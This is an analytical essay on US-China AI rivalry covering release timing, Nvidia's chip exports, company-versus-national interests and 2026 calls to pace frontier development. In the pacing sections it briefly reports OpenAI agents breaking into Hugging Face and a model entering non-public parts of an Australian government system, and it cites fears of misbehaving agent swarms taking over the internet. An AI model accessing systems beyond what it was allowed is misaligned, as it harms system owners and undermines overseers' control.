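Leading developers release models so often that many releases will fall close together by chance. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimates that they improve their best scores about every 2.6 to 4.8 months. If each of the five main American developers released improved models at random at that rate, the chance of at least one such release in the two weeks after any given Chinese release would be between 38 and 59 per cent. An American release ten days after a Chinese one is therefore weak evidence of a reaction.

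An event-timing study would test whether releases follow a rival's more often than this. It would need:

1. A rule for which releases count, set before looking at the dates, so that researchers cannot pick the pairs that fit.
2. The schedule each company had announced before the rival's release. By this test o3-mini was not a response to R1.
3. Separate estimates for domestic and foreign rivals. If an American company's next release comes sooner after a Google model than after a DeepSeek one, the company race is the stronger influence.
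4. A correction for the calendar. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when people in China spend more time online. R1 also came out shortly before the holiday.
5. Separate windows for different kinds of reaction. A company can change a price or a launch date within days, but needs months to train a new model.

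A study that looked only for releases close together could still miss reactions. *Racing to Release* (2026) examines models that developers adapted from open-weight ones on Hugging Face. Models that took longer to appear received less recognition, as did models released at the same time as many others. A developer who hears of a strong rival may therefore hurry to get ahead of it or wait until attention has moved on. This finding about adapted models may not hold for frontier developers, but it shows that companies can have commercial reasons for timing a release that are unrelated to a rival's nationality.

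No published study appears to have tested whether frontier developers time their releases to answer rivals. The closest ones measure how other people react:

- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at share prices around 29 frontier releases, including DeepSeek's. Shares that usually move most with AI news outperformed those that move least in the days around a release.
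- *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) studies how financial markets responded to 47 releases, 23 of them open and 24 closed. It leaves out Moonshot, Zhipu and Tencent, whose models have since become important.
- *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often developers copied software projects on the site GitHub around four American policy decisions. It assigns activity to China or the United States by the hour of the day, which is a rough guide to where people are.

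*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses a Granger test, which researchers could also apply to model releases. The test checks whether past values of one series improve forecasts of another, compared with forecasts based only on the second series' own past. Past American shares of AI publications did improve forecasts of China's share, but the paper treats this as only limited support for the idea that one country leads the other, because the test shows which change came first and not what caused it. Releases would be harder to test because there are far fewer of them, and surprises on the scale of R1 are rarer still. Internal emails or launch plans showing that a company moved a release date because of a rival would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

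## Where company profits and national rivalry conflict

To beat either a commercial rival or a foreign country, a model developer usually needs to build a better model soon. In chip sales, the two aims conflict because an American company can make money by supplying China.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

American export controls have barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips in China since 2022, so the company designed weaker ones for that market, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too. In August Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling high-end chips to China in return for export licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The deal covered sales that the government had blocked in April as a security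 risk.

Few sales followed. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, not to buy another Nvidia chip made for China, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed. In the three months to October 2025 Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call, out of total revenue of $57 billion. The government's 15 per cent of the H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million.

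In December 2025 Huang told reporters that China would not accept chips that Nvidia had degraded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The following Monday Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and raised the government's share to 25 per cent, Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii* reports. The H200, a Hopper chip, is two generations behind Nvidia's newest Rubin chips but much more capable than the H20.

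The rule that put this into effect in January 2026 limited shipments to China to half the quantity Nvidia shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The US government collected its 25 per cent as a tariff, so the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says this detour made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities. The tariff therefore gave Beijing another reason to refuse the chips.

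By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 AI chips each. Nvidia had delivered none, because the buyers held back after guidance from Beijing. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

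Sales then picked up. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed them into the mainland. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That was about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

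Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. That equalled 22 per cent of Nvidia's annualised revenue in late 2025 but only 11 per cent a year later, because sales elsewhere had doubled. Cloud companies were buying everything Nvidia could supply, so it could usually find another buyer for a chip it could not sell in China. The larger risk for Nvidia is that Huawei grows on Chinese demand and could later compete for Nvidia's customers in other countries.

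### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang made his case to two House committees on 1 December 2026. In his statement, which CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* reproduces, he argued that the United States gains when other countries build their AI on American hardware, because the government can then influence who gets the most advanced technology. He said that restricting American suppliers gives companies such as Huawei "a protected home market" in which to grow and develop rival standards. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up the lead to China. He accepted that national security must limit some sales.

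Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected this reasoning in a January 2026 essay, quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He wrote that the United States cannot get China "addicted" to American chips, because China will develop its own industry whatever Nvidia sells. He expects that to take many years and thinks sales give China "a big boost" in the meantime. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2025 that allowing H200 exports would cut the American advantage in AI computing power from about tenfold to at most fivefold in 2026, according to Patria.cz. The estimate reflects the sales the policy would permit, and actual sales were much smaller.

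The disagreement is about whether China would invest less in its own chips if its companies could buy Nvidia's. Beijing's conduct gives each side some support. Chinese companies wanted H200s, and officials held them back, presumably because they also expected imports to hurt Huawei. Huang is therefore probably right that Chinese companies would choose American chips if they were free to. But they aren't, which helps Amodei's argument more. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. A government that controls imports this way can get the foreign chips it needs and still guarantee customers for its own chipmakers.

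Dependence on American chips is also useful to Washington only if it can threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives buyers more reason to look elsewhere. When Beijing had to decide how many H200s to let in, Washington's April 2025 ban on H20 sales was a recent example.

Both men's positions suit their companies. Nvidia sells to almost everyone who trains large models, so it gains from every additional buyer. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and does not sell its models in China, so it loses no Chinese revenue when chip controls tighten. It also buys large amounts of computing power, and fewer chips for China could leave more for American developers. But controls also have support from outside the industry. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended controls on chipmaking equipment in June 2026 and said the American lead "has to be sustained".

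### Huang's resignation and its effect on the debate

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, but press reports had described him having several extramarital affairs. One was with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. They are also investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and did not give her sensitive information.

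On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The next day Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, but did not say why. The chair of Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Trump intervened, and the board reinstated Huang 11 days after he had resigned.

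The scandal strengthened opponents of chip sales, many of whom had opposed them long before. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, told Huang at a Senate hearing on 3 December, "I don't believe a single word that you say" (Broadband Breakfast, *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling*, 2026). A year earlier Ricketts had co-sponsored the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required the government, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those already allowed in China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang had successfully lobbied to keep chip restrictions out of the 2025 defence bill (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The administration did not turn against sales altogether, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in late November that no further restrictions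 were needed (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, wanted to know how Alice Huang had influenced Nvidia's thinking. Nvidia's commercial interest explains its position well enough without her. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that the relationship with her began in late 2024, but he had already told the Financial Times in May 2023 that China would build its own chips if it could not buy American ones.

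The hearings matter more for what they revealed about enforcement. Huang admitted that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally, and blamed companies several steps down the supply chain. He said Megaspeed had resisted Nvidia's attempts to inspect its equipment, after which Nvidia's general counsel put it on a no-sale list. In late November, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are banned in China, turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Huang's proposal to sell within limits works only if Nvidia or the government can find out where the chips end up. He told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

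The remote-access rule may affect more business than the end of H200 shipments. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. Licensed Hopper sales to China would have come to just under $10 billion at the October quarter's rate. Kress expected no effect on total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders from other customers. Both forecasts could be right if Nvidia sells the same capacity elsewhere.

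### Other conflicts between profit and rivalry

**Chinese models in American products.** Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Companies like these save money, but their choice helps Chinese developers gain users and influence over technical standards. Those developers earn little direct revenue from free downloads.

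Nvidia also benefits from Chinese models because they run on its chips. In December 2025 it advertised how much faster one of Moonshot's models ran on its Blackwell servers. It owns Hugging Face, where users download Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that open models matter to American leadership and that Americans should be able to use both open and closed ones. Nvidia publishes its own open models, so its position doesn't depend only on Chinese ones.

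Manus, which makes an AI agent that can do research and write reports, came from the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment round, the company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began a review in January, and in April the economic planning agency ordered the companies to cancel the deal. Officials had called the acquisition a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

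Meta had already built some of Manus's technology into its own products. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta cut off Manus's access to its data systems in June 2026 and that the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete some users' data. The purchase had helped Meta compete with other companies and the United States compete with China, because it brought a capable product and its engineers to an American company. The conflict was on the Chinese side, where the founders and investors wanted to sell but the government wanted to keep the technology. Moving the headquarters to Singapore did not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach, because two of the founders were in China when officials barred them from leaving.

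In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies whose majority owners are based in China or in other countries where it does not sell. The rule covers subsidiaries abroad, such as those in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion at the time.

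Anthropic's rule limiting Chinese-owned companies' use of Claude is a clearer case of a company giving up money for a position on China than any letter to the White House. The rule may also benefit Anthropic commercially, since it makes Claude harder to copy and supports the company's case for chip controls. But Chinese-owned companies could switch to other suppliers, and the accusations of distillation in February 2026 suggest that some users got around the limits with false accounts. Anthropic's lost revenue is therefore easier to see than any harm to China.

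**Foreign researchers.** The think tank MacroPolo found that among top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. American companies need these researchers to compete with one another, and suspicion of Chinese nationals can drive some of them away. The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and cited Anthropic's statements about China as one of his reasons. The June 2026 suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models and China's travel limits add to the problem.

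**Data centres in the Gulf.** In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus of up to five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined the first stage. Biden's diffusion rule had clashed with Nvidia's partnerships abroad (Fortune, 2025), but the Trump administration dropped the rule and later loosened export controls on the Emirates.

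People who want the United States to win its rivalry with China disagree about whether Gulf deals help or harm it. Supporters say that a Gulf state that builds on American chips won't build on Huawei's. Critics fear that Chinese companies will gain access to the chips, and that computing power the United States may need will sit in a foreign country. In a July 2025 memo that Wired published, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment, although he accepted that this would enrich authoritarian governments. Refusing would have left Anthropic with less capital than its American competitors.

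### Who gains from tension

The table sorts companies by what they sell. Tension here means measures such as chip controls, bans on foreign products and limits on investment.

| Main business | Examples | Gains from tension | Losses from tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips sold worldwide | Nvidia, AMD | Few | Sales to China and to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Closed frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Chinese competitors short of chips; military contracts | Some foreign customers and researchers |
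| Software for the military | Palantir | Higher defence spending | Few |
| Social media and advertising | Meta | Few | Chinese advertisers; acquisitions such as Manus |
| Products built on open-weight models | Airbnb, Cursor | None | Cheap Chinese models, if officials restrict them |
| Chinese chips | Huawei, Moore Threads | A protected home market | Foreign suppliers |
| Chinese models and cloud services | Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek | State investment and customers | The best chips; some foreign users |

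Some companies use rivalry with China to argue for policies they want, but can lose revenue when that rivalry restricts trade. The best example is Meta, which since at least 2018 has cited competition with China as a reason not to break it up. But Chinese businesses advertising to users abroad provided about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, or 11 per cent. A trade war that drove those advertisers away would cost Meta far more than the Manus deal did. Nvidia is in a similar position. Huang told Congress that "America must win the global AI competition" and argued that Nvidia should therefore be allowed to sell more chips, including to China.

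OpenAI gains from both the talk of a race with China and the policy measures that go with it. Companies such as Airbnb gain from neither, but they have less at stake in AI policy than Nvidia or OpenAI and have been much less prominent in the debate. Politicians therefore hear more from companies that benefit from the idea of a race than from companies that would bear the costs of one.

### What the conflicts imply about a single race

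The AI Now Institute's claim that the two races have merged fits OpenAI fairly well but not Nvidia, which supplies competitors on both sides and has spent years opposing its own government's main policy against China. American companies also want contradictory things in the name of the same national goal, so equating a company's success with the nation's would not help officials choose between Huang's position and Amodei's.

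Beijing has also put the state's long-term position ahead of what companies wanted at the time. It stopped Alibaba and ByteDance from buying chips that would have helped them compete with OpenAI, and it stopped the founders of Manus from selling their company.

Governments need bans, licences and travel limits only because companies would otherwise act differently. This suggests that the two races have not merged, even though the state prevailed in most of these conflicts, as when Nvidia stopped shipping to China and Meta gave up Manus. Trump's support for Huang is harder to explain, since it put the president on the company's side against much of his own party. It may show a different kind of merger, between one company and one politician, but Congress could still oppose them both.

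Even if governments stopped competing, the pursuit of profit could speed up AI development. Nvidia wants looser chip controls so that it can sell more chips to developers in both countries, who would use them to build stronger models sooner. Relaxing the controls might therefore ease the rivalry between the two governments while speeding up the competition between companies.

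## How domestic and Chinese rivals limit a slowdown

Nvidia's commercial interests often conflict with the US government's rivalry with China, but for companies that build frontier models, both commercial competition and that rivalry are mostly reasons to hurry. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless called for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing companies' development of frontier capabilities. Neither company was willing to slow down much on its own, and both had already made allowances for rivals in their safety policies.

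### Safety policies with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it requires. Under a provision added in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

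The provision applies to companies of any nationality, including Google and DeepSeek. OpenAI may have had a Chinese release in mind, since it had complained to the White House about DeepSeek's weak safeguards a month earlier.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which could be a company in any country.

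OpenAI's exception applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's applies whenever a rival is close behind. A rival usually is, because a new American model takes the top place on Epoch AI's index every few weeks. Anthropic's exception therefore depends mainly on OpenAI and Google, and a Chinese company would affect it only if Anthropic were far ahead of both.

Anthropic's exception has a reasonable basis, because a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when Anthropic would stop, since that depends partly on how the company judges its own lead.

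### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter aimed to give alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, time to catch up with capabilities. In response, mtslive's *America First* asked whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

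In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and Anthropic said in late August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The companies were mostly responding to accidents or weaknesses in their own safeguards, and planned to resume once they had fixed the problems.

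On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive asked for something broader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

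Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this at once.
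2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The United States' lead over China limits the second step. In a passage quoted by Qian, Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wanted to maximize the lead through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out the tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chip controls could ease that tension by slowing China more than pacing slows the United States.

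Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay too, according to The New Indian Express. Google nonetheless released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November. Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate their work on frontier models, not stop it, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

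### The November essays

On 30 November both companies went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold.

The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. One shared measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage from their September pause as one reason for common standards, which would let a company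 be careful without falling behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation and said Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The table compares these voluntary steps with the rules Amodei wants.

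| Subject | What Anthropic does voluntarily | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | Waits 14 days, on a trial basis | Wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Starting new training | Delayed by at least six weeks | Risk assessment first, and officials able to stop training that fails safety standards |

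Anthropic's 14-day wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone. Anthropic may have chosen a short trial to see how the rule works, but a company that waits alone also loses ground it would keep if its rivals had to wait too.

Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum in most areas and leave the states free to go further, whereas OpenAI had asked in 2025 for federal law to preempt state laws. He again ruled out stopping AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He acknowledged that a leading company has more power to raise its competitors' standards, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This complicates Anthropic's strategy, because the company needs to compete at the frontier to influence the others.

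### The answers from Washington

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. He also objected on the grounds of rivalry, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they build but stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) quotes both men from Reuters in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

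Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training and had tied the length of any slowdown to the American lead, so Johnson was answering a proposal that Amodei had not made. Johnson's objection would apply to a slowdown longer than that lead, but he did not say how long the lead was or how much of it the United States could safely use.

Others questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, called the proposal "a regulatory capture". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating frontier companies, which have many lawyers, would let them write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker.

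In September the White House settled for a voluntary accord on internal controls, which did not limit the pace of development. Congress passed no limit either. The Democratic majorities that take over in January may be more willing to pass one, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may not welcome any bill.

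### The answers from Beijing

The Chinese foreign ministry's warning against "fear-mongering" left open whether China would slow down. Chinese researchers were more direct in December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests.

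Gao and Gong accepted some restraint. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which overlaps with Amodei's concern about AI that builds its successors. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set.

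China's premier, Li Qiang, also expressed concern in June about "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports. Gao and Gong advise the government but do not speak for it, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. No Chinese official has publicly offered to slow development in exchange for American restraint.

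### Does the call protect market leaders?

Many Chinese commentators saw the American proposals as a way for leading companies to stay ahead. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that these companies wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". He also thought the timing suited Anthropic, because a call for caution could make slower revenue growth look responsible to investors. Amodei's September essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing became public.

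The newspaper listed Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wanted the others to.

Anthropic has since postponed a training run, which counts against Ma's prediction, though a six-week delay is a small test. The purchases are also weaker evidence than they look, because a company can buy computing power to serve customers while training new models more slowly, and Amodei had not proposed limiting sales.

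Some parts of his plan would favor leading companies. Audits and risk assessments cost large and smaller frontier developers roughly the same, so they burden the smaller ones more. The waiting period would mainly burden the leader, because it would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones. While the leader waits to use its best model for research, a follower can keep catching up. A company that only wanted to protect its position probably wouldn't ask for that rule.

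The Chinese critics have a stronger case on chip controls and restrictions on distillation, which would hold back Chinese companies without limiting Anthropic. Amodei defends both as conditions for slowing down safely. But if Congress adopted the controls without the waiting period, Anthropic would gain an advantage over its Chinese competitors and nobody would have to slow down.

### How large a lead would be enough?

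Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Several had told her that tighter chip controls would make slowing down more comfortable, but none could name a figure. She concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was the larger the lead, the better. If so, people can argue against a slowdown by saying the United States should get further ahead first, however large its lead already is.

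She argues that the problem is more psychological than technical, because evidence that American models are ahead does not reassure people who fear China's other strengths, such as its engineers, data or electricity supply. On talent, she cites a study that found 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. On data, she argues that Chinese and American laboratories begin by training on largely the same, mostly Western internet. Recent progress depends more on specialised training data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is much less developed than the American one.

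In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not explained which capabilities the US lead should cover, how large it should be, how long it must last, or how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

The best reply to Amodei's arithmetic is that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than it implies, because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months. It then cites an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute attributes the roughly six-month difference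 to distillation.

If that is right, Chinese progress depends partly on when American models come out. For example, if American companies held each new model back for six extra months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for a model to copy, so the true gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would leave weaker models and methods for China to steal.

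Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, comes closest to naming a figure. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed increases less than proportionally with computing power, so he estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. He suggests that the United States could, for example, use twice as much computing power for AI research as China does and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Unlike the goal of a lead "as large as possible", a ratio like that has an end point, and officials could at least try to monitor it.

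Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would lose much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. Time spent on security would help protect the lead, since a country that steals a model's weights can catch up almost immediately.

These estimates are uncertain because evidence on distillation is scarce and the benefit China gets from it may be shrinking. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects them to find ways around this.

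Measures against distillation also weaken part of the argument for pacing. If Chinese companies could no longer learn from American models, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China. Amodei's plan therefore relies more on chip controls than ChinaTalk's reasoning does, and Parrack himself treats the failure of those controls as a serious objection.

These calculations answer the technical part of Qian's objection, since they show that the United States could probably slow down to a limited extent without losing its lead. They do not answer the psychological part, because American officials rejected pacing when they already had a large lead in computing power. Anthropic describes the American task as largely "to avoid squandering our advantage". To show that Qian is wrong, an official would have to commit in advance to a measurable lead at which the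 government would accept a slowdown, and none has publicly done so.

### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They did not agree to discuss the pace of AI development. The White House called it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

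The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system during training and testing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that if American AI agents did the same to Chinese infrastructure, Washington might struggle to convince Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

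Bessent said in early November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese foreign ministry's public summary did not list that subject. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after a warning.

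Trump and Xi were expected to take the plan further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI there, according to the South China Morning Post. Officials may have met privately, but in December the status of both the channel and the dialogue was unclear. Gong said the two sides still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

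Huang's resignation from Nvidia and the new rule on remote access to American chips had made the days before the summit awkward. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times had not expected the Nvidia scandal to block the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk about AI, but considered an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

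A treaty limiting the pace of AI development would also be hard to enforce. Amodei cites the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles, as a model for limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside companies could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

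### Which rival sets the limit

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay could use up most of any lead Anthropic had over OpenAI or Google, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. American rivals therefore limit how long one company can slow down alone, and China becomes the main limit only if the American companies slow down together.

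AI companies can hardly agree to slow development without the government, because competitors that do so risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked for government help with the second step of his plan. Washington declined, which left the companies with a commercial reason to hurry as well as the fear of China. The United States could remove much of the commercial pressure on its own by imposing the same waiting period on every American developer.

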